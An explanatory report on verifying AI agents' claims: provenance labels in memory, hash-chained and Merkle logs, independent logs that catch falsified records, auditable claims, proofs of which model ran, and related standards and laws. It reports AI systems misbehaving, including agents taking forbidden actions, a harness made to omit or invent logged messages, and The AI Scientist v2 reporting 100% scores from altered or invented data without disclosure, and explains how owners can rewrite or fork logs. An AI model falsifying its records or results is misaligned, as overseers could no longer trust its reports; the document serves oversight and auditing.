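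Zhan and colleagues found a similar loss when agents write to long-term memory. They combined seven ways of writing memories with seven language models and gave each combination 350 claims from sources that did not authorise a particular use. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim lost the source information that should have prevented that use. The remaining combination saved none of the claims. On average, the combinations saved 26% of the claims, and about two-thirds of those lost their source information.

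Instructions helped, but not enough. When Zhan and colleagues made the models save the important claim, 55.8% of all claims lost their status. Telling them to preserve the source as well reduced this to 9.9%.

Where the software puts the label makes a large difference. Agents still took the forbidden action in 40.5% of cases when the text of the memory described the source, compared with 5.8% when a separate field held a correct label and the text didn't mention the source. In a test of a complete system, automatically assigned labels cut forbidden actions from 16.9% to 0% and barely changed success on permitted tasks. But these labels record what a source may authorise, and the test's policy gave every tool output the lowest authority, so they would not separate a laboratory reading from plumbing_expert's guess.

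In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) tested labels more like those used for claims. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms, with the source and degree of certainty either in labelled fields or in a bracketed aside, and had a model compress each one along with other notes. Under tight word limits, Haiku 4.5 kept the qualification 30.3% of the time when it was in fields and 14.4% when it was in an aside, while Sonnet 4.5 kept it 56.1% and 40.8% of the time. Making the aside longer didn't help. Even with labelled fields, the models often lost the qualification, so the harness should copy labels itself and leave the model to shorten only the text.

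The labels must also be right. Wang, Goyal and colleagues gave agents a separate field listing who could see each fact. With correct fields, GPT-5-mini revealed nothing it shouldn't in 48 tests. It leaked information in 4 tests when 10% of the entries were wrong, and in 44 when the researchers reversed the permissions. A harness that copies labels exactly will also copy the wrong ones, so each label should come with the number of the log entry behind it. An agent that receives "lead supply pipe, inferred, entry 12" can then look up the building's age in the log and judge the inference again.

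## Showing that a record is unaltered and complete

A label that points to a log entry is useful only if the entry still holds what the recorder wrote. Most logs are ordinary files, so anyone with permission to edit the file could change a lead reading from 12 to 2 and replace any hash stored beside it.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

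Hₙ = SHA-256(Hₙ₋₁ ‖ entry n).

Here is a log with three entries. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent asks for lead readings from 1–5 March | 0000 | 4d1a |
| 2 | The laboratory's database returns 12 µg/L | 4d1a | 83f0 |
| 3 | The agent writes its answer | 83f0 | c27b |

Suppose someone changes the 12 to a 2.

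1. A checking program recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets b95e, which doesn't match the stored 83f0.
2. If the editor replaces 83f0 with b95e, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 still lists 83f0 as the previous hash.
3. If the editor corrects that too, the hash of entry 3 no longer matches c27b.
4. If the editor replaces c27b with the new hash, 1e66, every check passes.

The chain therefore reveals a change to one entry if the later entries are left as they were, but not if the owner recomputes everything from that entry on.

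In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) measured how long chaining takes, using a small open-source library that records the steps of AI-assisted work. Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 microseconds for adding it to a plain list. That is 93 times as long, but still negligible next to a call to a language model. The library checked a chain of 100,000 events in 1.21 seconds. Nakrani also edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an event in 2,000 test chains, and the library detected the change every time.

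At the library's recording speed, a dishonest owner could rebuild a chain of 100,000 events in about four seconds. Nakrani acknowledges that an owner could rebuild a chain and leaves the remedy to future work.

### Checkpoints outside the owner's control

The remedy is a checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash that the log's owner can't change. If the school sends c27b to the water company on 5 March and later presents a chain in which entry 3 has the hash 1e66, the company will know that somebody rewrote the chain. The company doesn't need to see the log beforehand, and it can't learn anything about the readings from c27b.

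Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone caught every reordering and nine of the ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last event, which has no successor to expose them. (Removing the last event from any chain leaves a shorter valid chain, so presumably none of Nakrani's test deletions did only that.)

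Checking the chain also failed to detect any of the ten forks. In a fork, the owner keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Both versions are valid chains, so checking one doesn't reveal that the other exists. Comparing the versions with a published checkpoint exposed all ten forks.

A checkpoint protects only the entries before it. Someone who takes over the recording machine can rewrite everything since the last checkpoint and write false entries from then on. With one event per second and a checkpoint every 100 events, they could rewrite up to 100 seconds of history.

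### Merkle trees

A chain is inconvenient for checking a single entry. To connect entry 5 to a checkpoint at entry 1,000,000, a program has to recompute nearly a million hashes. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, remains. With four entries whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the root is

SHA-256(SHA-256(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ SHA-256(h₃ ‖ h₄)).

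Suppose an auditor holds the root and wants to check entry 3. The owner supplies the entry, h₄ and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with h₄, combines that with the other hash, and compares the outcome with the root. The two supplied hashes form an inclusion proof.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels holds up to 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, so an inclusion proof for one entry among a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The auditor doesn't need to see the other entries. Building the trees is also fast. The software in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) processed over 130,000 log entries per second.

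Agent Flight Recorder builds a tree for every 100 events, chains the roots together, and publishes them on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party can rewrite. Publishing 1,000 roots for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheap blockchain network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties haven't agreed in advance on a neutral party to hold the checkpoints. Otherwise, a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler.

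The reported overhead of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event includes plain logging, which took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes on its own. The protection added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the software was preparing a blockchain transaction.

### Events missing from the log

Suppose the school's agent queried the laboratory's database twice. The first query returned 15 and the second returned 12, but the log contains only the second. Every hash and the checkpoint still match because the recorder never wrote an entry for the first query, so the log is incomplete even though nobody altered it.

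Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that a hash chain can pass verification even when the log is incomplete or false. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding assistant, and then made aider falsify what it logged. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

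Unmodified software also loses events. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It failed to save replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

Finding such gaps requires a second log that the harness doesn't write. A harness has to contact the model and act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues placed recorders at both points. One logged all messages to and from the model, and the other logged every program that started and every file that changed. Software then compared these logs with the harness's own to find omissions, which appeared only in the recorders' logs, and inventions or alterations, which appeared only in the harness's.

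This comparison caught all 28 false logs. In a stricter test, the researchers set their rules before the runs, and the software found 64 of 66 planted alterations. It reported no false additions in the 84 unaltered logs, though it found real omissions by SWE-agent in 15 of them. Setting the rules first matters because, in an earlier test, the rules set beforehand wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs, and exceptions added afterwards cut this to one.

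The outside log can't show whether the harness changed a run's last tool output, because that output never goes back to the model. Whoever operates the recorder could also falsify the log. To test for this, Dai and colleagues compared 708 logged calls with the model provider's copies, and all of them matched. The runs lasted at most seven minutes, so the method's performance on long tasks is unknown.

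For the school, the laboratory's own record of incoming queries could serve as the second log. It would list both queries, so comparing it with the agent's log would reveal the missing 15.

### Auditable claims and the March emails

Which outside record an auditor needs depends on the claim. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts a rule from financial auditing and calls a claim about an agent auditable only if somebody has specified four things before the check:

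- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "our agent is safe" cannot be audited because it doesn't specify a policy or the actions it covers. An auditable claim gets one of three verdicts. It is contradicted if the records show that at least one covered action broke the policy. It is supported if independent evidence shows that the records captured every covered action, and each action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

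Zhao illustrates the method with an invented firm that says "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The auditable version of this claim covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Under version 3 of the firm's policy, each of these emails needed a grant, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash and that a signed-in person approved beforehand. An authorization server logs the grants, a mail gateway logs the deliveries, and the agent keeps its own log.

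| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step | The claim is undecidable, because settings don't record emails |
| For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server shows a prior approval | This email complied |
| For another, the agent's log shows a confirmation in its chat window, but the server's complete log has no matching grant | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
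| For another, the agent's log names no grant, and the server lost its log for that hour | This email is undecidable |
| The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway lists four | The fourth email is undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

The chat confirmation doesn't meet the policy, which requires a grant for that recipient and attachment. The confirmation shows only that the interface recorded a click under a user's account. Neither kind of record shows what the person understood when approving.

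Zhao proves that support is impossible unless the evidence meets three conditions.

1. **Coverage.** The evidence must rule out an unrecorded violation, usually through a record that the audited party doesn't write.
2. **Authorization.** An independent record must tie the approval to the details of the action, such as the recipient and the attachment.
3. **Completeness as well as integrity.** Signatures and hash chains on the agent's own log can't replace that independent coverage.

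The proofs compare two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

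Zhao's model assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, whereas half of Dai and colleagues' false aider logs contained inventions. A single unapproved email among 10,000 is enough for a verdict that the claim is contradicted, so an auditor should also report the number of violations. Zhao didn't run any agents or test whether auditors make fewer mistakes when they use the method.

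The school could make its own claim auditable: "Every lead reading in the agent's March reports matches a row that the laboratory's database returned." An auditor could settle whether this is true using the reports, the agent's log and the laboratory's query log. Those records wouldn't be enough to settle whether the agent had good grounds for inferring that there was a lead pipe, because that takes judgement.

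### Proofs of which model ran

Even a complete log of messages doesn't show what ran on the provider's machines, so a provider could advertise one model and run a cheaper one. Outsiders can check for this with several methods, some of which take far more resources than others.

Cryptographic proofs give the strongest guarantee. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, such as a Merkle root. With each answer, it sends a proof that these weights turned this prompt into this answer. Random tests can catch errors with much less work than repeating the computation. For example, to check that multiplying the tables of numbers A and B gives C, the checker picks a random list of numbers, r, and tests whether A(Br) = Cr, which avoids multiplying A by B. If the checker draws the numbers in r from about two billion values and does the arithmetic modulo a prime of that size,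 a wrong C passes at most about once in two billion tries. Proofs for language models apply related tests to every step.

The time needed to prove a model's output has fallen quickly. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimated that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days, assuming a separate proof for each token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU), for about 6.4 cents.

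Anthropic's FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, at about 110 tokens per second on one GPU, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A single request takes longer. *Maverick* (2026), which describes a separate system with the same name as the model, cites 58.8 seconds to prove the next token after a 1,024-token prompt.

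| Method | Extra work for the provider | What the checker needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 41–50 times the ordinary computation | A 135 MiB proof and 19 seconds | The provider must run an integer version of the model |
| FlashProve | About 72–94 times the ordinary computation | A 19 MB proof and about 20 seconds | By default, a proof covers only one token |
| TOPLOC | 0.26 milliseconds per token | A copy of the model | Another model or a person may have written the text |
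| Token-DiFR | None | A copy of the model and the random seed | Small changes can take thousands of tokens to detect |

FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, so they don't reveal the weights. Sable's proofs are not, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. The description of FlashProve's one-token default comes from Solberg, who develops the rival system.

Exact proofs require exact arithmetic, which ordinary inference doesn't provide. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that ran the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and got 80 different outputs because of rounding. Sable therefore uses integers throughout. Its version of the 32-billion-parameter model has the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions, so the proof is about a slightly different model.

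In TOPLOC, the provider saves a 258-byte fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the model's last layer every 32 tokens. The checker runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the resulting values with the fingerprint, allowing for small rounding differences. TOPLOC made no errors in Ong and colleagues' tests, which included swapped models and altered prompts. But *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that TOPLOC misses changes that leave those values intact.

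Karvonen and colleagues point out a larger gap, which is that the fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. Someone could type "Lead was 2 micrograms per litre", run the sentence through the right model and save a valid fingerprint. In their own method, Token-DiFR, the provider and checker use the same random seed, so they should choose nearly the same tokens. Over 98% of tokens matched in tests, and those in a typed sentence would probably match much less often.

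Checks can require less computation from the provider if the user accepts a weaker guarantee or does some of the work. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only a sample of it. With Maverick, the user's computer does the checking and the provider does no extra work. The user stores 3.3 GB of data for a model whose weights take up about 400 GB.

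In hardware attestation, a chip with a built-in secret key signs a hash of the software it loaded, and the user compares that hash with the published one. This avoids the heavy computation needed to prove each calculation, but the user has to trust the chip's maker and the security of the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the agent's tool gateway on such hardware too, which would make it harder for an operator to bypass the recorder.

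All these methods could help show that the model in use is the one outsiders evaluated, a use that *AViD Workshop 2026* highlights. They don't show that the model's answers are true. Basu notes that a model can correctly compute a hallucination, and the proof will still be valid. The proof also takes the prompt as given, so it would remain valid if the harness had changed the laboratory's 12 to a 2 before passing it to the model.

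### Privacy and deletion

People may have a legal right to have their personal data deleted from a log, but deleting an entry breaks a hash chain, just as tampering would.

The usual solution is to keep the content outside the chain. AuditWeave can record a document's hash in place of the document, and Agent Flight Recorder chains short records that contain a hash of each event's content. The owner can then delete the content without breaking the chain.

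The remaining hash may still reveal personal data that is easy to guess. If it is the hash of a pupil's date of birth, there are only about 6,600 possible dates in 18 years, and a computer can hash them all and find the match in well under a second. Phone numbers and test results have the same weakness. Adding a long random number, called a salt, to the data before hashing prevents this as long as the salt stays secret. Once the owner has deleted both the data and every copy of the salt, nobody can use the hash to test a guess.

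Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the content, so an owner can also erase it by destroying the key. But deleting only an event's key isn't enough, because the software can recalculate it from the key for its batch, and the batch's key from a master secret. Erasing one family's data could therefore mean destroying the master secret and losing the rest of the log, unless the owner first re-encrypts everything else. A separate random key for each person would avoid this. The chain also keeps a hash of the unencrypted content, so guessable data needs a salt as well. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person.

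A deletion should have its own log entry, with the date, the reason and who ordered it. Otherwise an auditor can't distinguish a lawful deletion from an attempt to hide a bad reading. Claims that depended on the deleted data may become impossible to confirm or refute.

Keeping a second log makes privacy harder to protect, because personal data is then in two places and has to be deleted from both. Dai and colleagues' outside log needed slightly more storage than the logs it checked. Zhao recommends that the second log keep only the fields the verdict depends on, with limits on access and storage time. For the March emails, the gateway could keep the recipient, the attachment's hash, the time and the sending account, but not the message. This list still includes an email address, which is personal data.

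## Standards and laws on labels and logs

The school and the water company could agree between themselves what the agent's log should contain. Organisations that have never dealt with each other need shared formats, which standards bodies and lawmakers have begun to write. Most of these standards and laws cover who or what made a piece of content, and a few partly cover how a claim is known. The European Union's main rule on logs requires only that software be able to record events.

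### The AIAST label in health records

Many hospitals exchange data in FHIR, a format from the standards organisation HL7. FHIR divides a patient's record into resources, such as an Observation for a blood-pressure reading or a Condition for a diagnosis. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a guide to labelling resources that AI has produced or changed.

The label is the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". Under HL7's *Requirements*, a resource must carry the code if AI influenced any part of it. Software can also attach the code to single elements to show which parts the AI supplied.

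Suppose a clinic's AI helps to fill in a patient's blood-pressure history.

| Entry | How it got there | Kind of claim | AIAST label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150/95 in January | A nurse measured it and typed it in | Observed | No |
| 148/94 in February | The patient missed the appointment, and the AI estimated a value with a statistical model | Simulated | Yes |
| 152/96 in March | The AI copied it from a scan of the nurse's note | Reported | Yes |
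| Hypertension | The AI concluded it from the readings | Inferred | Yes |

The copied reading, the estimate and the diagnosis all get the same label. A doctor who doubted the copied reading could check the scan, but no document could confirm the February estimate, because nobody took the patient's blood pressure that month. In a similar example from HL7's *General Guidance*, part of an earlier version of the guide, an AI turns a PDF of a blood-sugar test into FHIR resources, all of which should carry the label.

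Element labels help when a person and an AI both contribute to a resource. If the nurse types 152/96 and the AI adds the interpretation "high", a label on the interpretation shows which part came from the AI. If the AI supplied both, both elements carry the same code. The resource type gives a further hint, since a Condition usually involves a judgement, but an Observation can hold either a measurement or an estimate.

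A separate Provenance record can hold much more, including the AI system's name and version, its prompt, the patient data it received and the person who reviewed the result. With this record, the doctor could see that the diagnosis rested partly on an estimate. But none of the fields HL7 lists for it shows whether the AI copied, inferred or estimated a value. The record is also optional, and HL7 warns that AI may have been involved even when there is no record.

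HL7's earlier version included experimental codes for finer labels, because AIAST doesn't show details such as whether a clinician reviewed the AI's output. According to HL7's list of changes, the current version drops these codes, makes the basic label mandatory and adds a way to record how certain an AI inference is. The certainty field is useful, but a result recorded as 95% certain is still an estimate.

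The label also depends on the honesty and competence of whoever applies it. HL7 treats it as a declaration by the system that produced the data, and the guide doesn't cover detecting AI use. An unlabelled reading may therefore come from software that doesn't follow the guide.

HL7 labels version 1.0.0 "trial use". The current text is a continuous build, which its developers keep changing, and HL7 marks it as not an authorised publication.

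### C2PA and the IPTC source types

For images, video and audio, C2PA provides the signed record and the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) provides a vocabulary for describing how the content originated. A C2PA record contains assertions, such as "this program cropped the image". The software lists the assertions' hashes and signs the list. C2PA calls this signed list a "claim", although it is not a statement about the world. One assertion normally holds a hash of the file's content, which ties the record to that file.

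An assertion about how someone created the file can include an IPTC digital source type. These are some of the types, with invented examples.

| Source type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Digital capture | A camera or recorder captured a real scene | A photograph of the school's supply pipe |
| Computational capture | A device captured several frames of a real scene and merged them automatically | A phone's high-contrast photograph of the pipe, merged from three exposures |
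| Data-driven media | A person or program turned data into a picture | A bar chart of lead levels |
| Trained algorithmic media | A model trained on existing content generated it | An AI-generated picture of a lead pipe |

Distinguishing digital from computational capture is useful because many phone photographs combine several exposures. IPTC's definition of computational capture allows signal processing and non-generative AI. But the type doesn't record how much of the picture the captured data determine, which was the central question for reconstructed medical scans.

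None of these types shows whether a caption is true. A genuine photograph of a lead pipe might carry the caption "The school's supply pipe" although it shows the pipe next door. Someone could also photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen. The camera would correctly record a digital capture and sign it, because it did photograph a real screen.

Reports have the same problem. A bar chart counts as "data-driven media" whether its bars show the laboratory's reading of 12 or the plumbing model's prediction of 3. C2PA has its own source type for data that a trained model generated, which is closer to a label for simulated claims. But that type applies to a whole data file, and a table could mix measured and generated rows.

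### The Substrate Provenance Grammar

*Substrate-Provenance Annotation Grammar for Large-Language-Model Output* (Morrison, 2026) proposes a label for each assertion in a model's answer. It is an individual's Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not adopted it as a standard, and the August 2026 version expires on 10 February 2027.

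Morrison wants software to distinguish three cases that can look identical in prose.

- The model relied on its training and consulted no outside source, as with the remark about filters.
- The model consulted a source that agreed with the assertion, as when the laboratory's database returned 12 and the agent wrote 12.
- The model consulted a source that did not agree and made the assertion anyway, as it would if the database returned 12 and the agent wrote 2.

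Seven of the eight entries in the proposed vocabulary name kinds of outside source ("substrates"), such as a file's contents, a code repository's history or the answer from an outside data service. The eighth, "unverified-inference", covers assertions that no listed source backed up. A further label, "decayed-to-uncertainty", covers assertions whose supporting observation was too old by the time the model wrote them. Software must treat any label it doesn't recognise as unverified-inference, so that a company can't invent a new source to make its assertions look better supported.

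These labels don't fully separate Morrison's three cases. The remark about filters and the false 2 would both be labelled unverified-inference, because no source backed up either, so the reader would not learn that the agent had contradicted the laboratory. If the laboratory's database and the plumbing model both ran as outside data services, the measured 12 and the simulated 3 would also have the same label.

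Morrison suggests requiring support from two different kinds of source before anyone acts on an assertion, or three if the action affects the outside world. Counting kinds of source is a poor test of independence. If a colleague types "the supply pipe is lead" into a file and saves it in a code repository, the file's contents, a text search and the repository's history would count as three kinds, although all three repeat one guess. Readings from two independent laboratories' databases would count as only one kind.

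Morrison acknowledges that a model can make up its labels. The draft provides no cryptographic link between a label and a source, and it forbids readers to treat a label as evidence that a source agreed. For the threshold of three, the reader must therefore repeat each query and confirm the result. The threshold of two accepts unconfirmed labels, so a model could meet it by inventing both.

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

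The EU AI Act's logging rule applies to high-risk systems. These include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and law enforcement (Annex III), and AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (Annex I). The school's agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, since it only answers questions about the water.

Under the rule, which the European Commission reproduces in *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, following the system's performance after its release, and monitoring its operation.

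Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a wanted person's face in a crowd. The log must include

- when each use started and ended;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the people who verified the result.

This is enough to begin checking a claim that the system found a match. It helps much less with a claim that someone wasn't there, because the minimum doesn't include inputs that produced no match. If the system missed someone, the log might not contain the image an auditor would need.

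For all other high-risk systems, the developer must work out which events are relevant. Zhao notes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A log could record every query's time and duration and still omit the result, as OpenTelemetry's default settings do. Other articles of the Act require companies to keep logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a claim that people rely on for years.

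Article 12 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

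### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 concerns disclosure and isn't limited to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains the article's four main duties. A provider is whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is whoever uses one professionally.

| Paragraph | Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
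|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact with people | Design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI | The fact is obvious |
| 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | Mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable | The AI only does standard editing or makes no substantial change |
| 50(3) | Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data | Tell the people exposed to the system | Permitted criminal investigation |
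| 50(4) | Deployers who publish deepfakes, or AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | For text, a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility |

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

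These duties concern what produced the content and don't cover how its claims are known, so the same mark would apply to both the laboratory's reading and the guess about filters.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not legally binding, distinguish observing from generating. Mere recordings of data, such as a smart meter's readings or a vehicle's location, need no mark. But short sequences of numbers are also exempt, whatever their origin, so a bare "12" needs no mark whether a sensor recorded it or a language model guessed it.

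The guidelines also exempt an agent's intermediate reasoning, its web requests, and messages that pass only between machines. Auditors need many of these items to reconstruct how an agent reached a claim, so companies need a reason other than Article 50 to keep them. Recital 133 of the Act mentions methods for proving provenance, but the guidelines don't require providers to keep a full provenance chain.

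The exception for reviewed text relates more closely to what claims are based on. The reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spelling check or a review by another AI isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if AI substantially changes the text after the review.

This gives publishers a good incentive to check their claims, but it makes a missing label hard to interpret. Suppose the school publishes two unlabelled reports, one that a teacher wrote and one that an AI wrote and a water engineer checked. Readers couldn't tell which was which. They also couldn't tell whether the engineer had found a source for the remark about filters or just thought it sounded right.

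In June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that signatories combine several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata. C2PA is one way to supply that metadata, with the limits already described.

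### Police reports and courtroom evidence in the United States

California goes further than Article 50 for official police reports. Under Senate Bill 524, in force since 1 January 2026, a report written wholly or partly with AI must disclose that use. The officer must also sign the report to confirm that they have reviewed its contents and that the facts are true and correct.

The police must keep the AI's first draft and an audit trail for as long as they keep the official report. The audit trail must identify at least the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage the AI used to produce the report.

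Suppose an AI drafts a report from an officer's body camera recording, and the final version says "The driver smelled of alcohol." A camera can't record a smell. If the sentence is missing from the first draft, the officer or a later round of AI editing added it, and a lawyer can ask the officer about it. If it is already in the first draft, the lawyer can check whether anyone on the recording mentioned a smell. If nobody did, and the AI had no other source, the AI probably made it up.

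The law doesn't require provenance for each claim. The audit trail has to identify the footage, but not the moment in it that supports each sentence, the prompt or the model's version. The officer signs the whole report, and so vouches equally for a car's registration number, which the camera recorded, and for a remark that only the AI supplied. Still, a first draft and its source footage are unusually good evidence, and most of the other rules in this section don't require anyone to keep either.

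Courts face the related question of when to accept a machine's output as evidence. The committee that advises the US federal courts on evidence has proposed a new rule, Rule 707, for machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. If the same evidence would need to meet the standard for expert testimony when a person gave it, the machine's output would have to meet that standard too. The judge would ask whether the output

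- would help the court decide a disputed fact;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments, such as a thermometer.

If parents sued over the school's water and offered the plumbing model's prediction of 3 without an expert, a judge asking these questions would cover much of the minimum record for a simulated claim. A model whose developers had tested it only on houses might well fail the last question. Rule 707 thus concerns how a claim is known, but it would not create any records, and a party that had kept none would struggle to answer the judge.

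The committee has also drafted Rule 901(c), on suspected deepfakes, but has held it in reserve. Someone who challenged a recording would first have to offer evidence that AI had fabricated it. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. This test concerns only the file's history, so a recording could pass even if everyone speaking in it was mistaken.

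Neither proposal is in force. The public comment period for Rule 707 ended in February 2026, and the rule could not take effect before December 2027 on the usual timetable for changing the federal rules.

### The case for a common claim-level label

If organisations don't share a vocabulary, the basis of a claim can be lost when a report moves between them. Suppose the school's software labels the 12 as observed and the 3 as simulated, but the water company's software labels both as "tool output". Nobody at the company can then tell which number was measured and which was predicted. With shared labels, the company's software could block repairs from being scheduled based on merely plausible claims, whichever AI wrote them.

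Such a label wouldn't need a new file format, because FHIR, C2PA and W3C PROV all let developers add their own fields. Developers mainly need to agree on what to put in them. Biolink has separate fields for how a statement is known and who produced it, which shows that a small vocabulary can work, at least in biomedical databases.

The effort required is a serious objection to detailed logs and labels. HL7's earlier guidance describes its fullest level of recording as very verbose and suggests that it may not be worth continuing after an AI model's initial use. At two minutes per claim, a person would need ten hours to label a report with 300 claims. Software could label the claims that restate a tool's output, but if 100 others needed a person's judgement, they would still take more than three hours. It would make sense to start with the claims that people will act on, such as the lead level.

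Labels can also give false assurance. When a few sentences are labelled "merely plausible", readers may assume that someone has checked the rest. Marking unexamined claims "not determined" would reduce this risk, but only if readers noticed the label.

The hardest objection to answer is that the label usually comes from the party being checked. Under HL7, the system that produced the data declares the label. Morrison's label comes from the AI system itself, and in California the officer who used the AI vouches for the result. A company selling an AI research assistant would have a reason to label its claims "inferred" rather than "merely plausible".

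These objections are weaker against a label that readers can check than against one they have to take on trust. A common format should therefore include who or what assigned the label and which log entry supports it. For important claims, it should also point to a record that the AI's operator didn't write. An outsider could then show that a label was wrong.

| Standard or law | Records who or what made the content? | Records how a claim is known? | Records events? | Unit | Status in December 2026 |
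|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HL7's AIAST label | Only that AI had some influence | No | No | Resource or element | Trial use; current build not an authorised publication |
| HL7's Provenance record | Yes | Partly, through the AI's inputs | Partly | Resource or element | Optional part of the same guide |
| C2PA | Yes | No | Edits that the software declares | File | Published standard |
| IPTC source types | Broadly, such as captured or generated | No | No | File | Published vocabulary |
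| W3C PROV | Yes | Partly, through derivation links | Yes | Any item | Published standard |
| Biolink's two fields | Yes | Yes | No | Statement | Published schema |
| Substrate Provenance Grammar | No | Partly, by the kind of source consulted | Optional time and identifier of an observation | Assertion | Individual's draft; expires 10 February 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | No | No | Yes | High-risk system | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
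| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, whether AI was involved | No | No | Interaction or piece of content | In force |
| California's Senate Bill 524 | Yes | Partly, through the footage used | First draft and a basic audit trail | Police report | In force |
| Proposed Rule 707 | No | A judge would assess it, but the rule creates no record | No | Piece of evidence | Not in force |

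## What audits and re-runs have found

Logs and labels are worth keeping only if they help people find errors. Several research teams have tested whether they do by giving auditors AI-written work containing known faults, with or without the record of how it was produced.

### Four faults in AI-written papers

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for four faults. Both systems plan machine learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results.

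- **Inappropriate benchmark selection:** choosing easy test datasets, so that a method looks better than it is.
- **Data leakage:** letting test data influence training.
- **Metric misuse:** reporting whichever measure of success looks best.
- **Post-hoc selection bias:** trying many methods on the test data and reporting only the winner.

Luo and colleagues gave the systems an invented puzzle so that the answers couldn't have been learned in training. In one experiment, they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a perfect method should have scored only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had cut down the supplied dataset or made up a new one, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this, so someone who read only the paper would have seen an excellent result.

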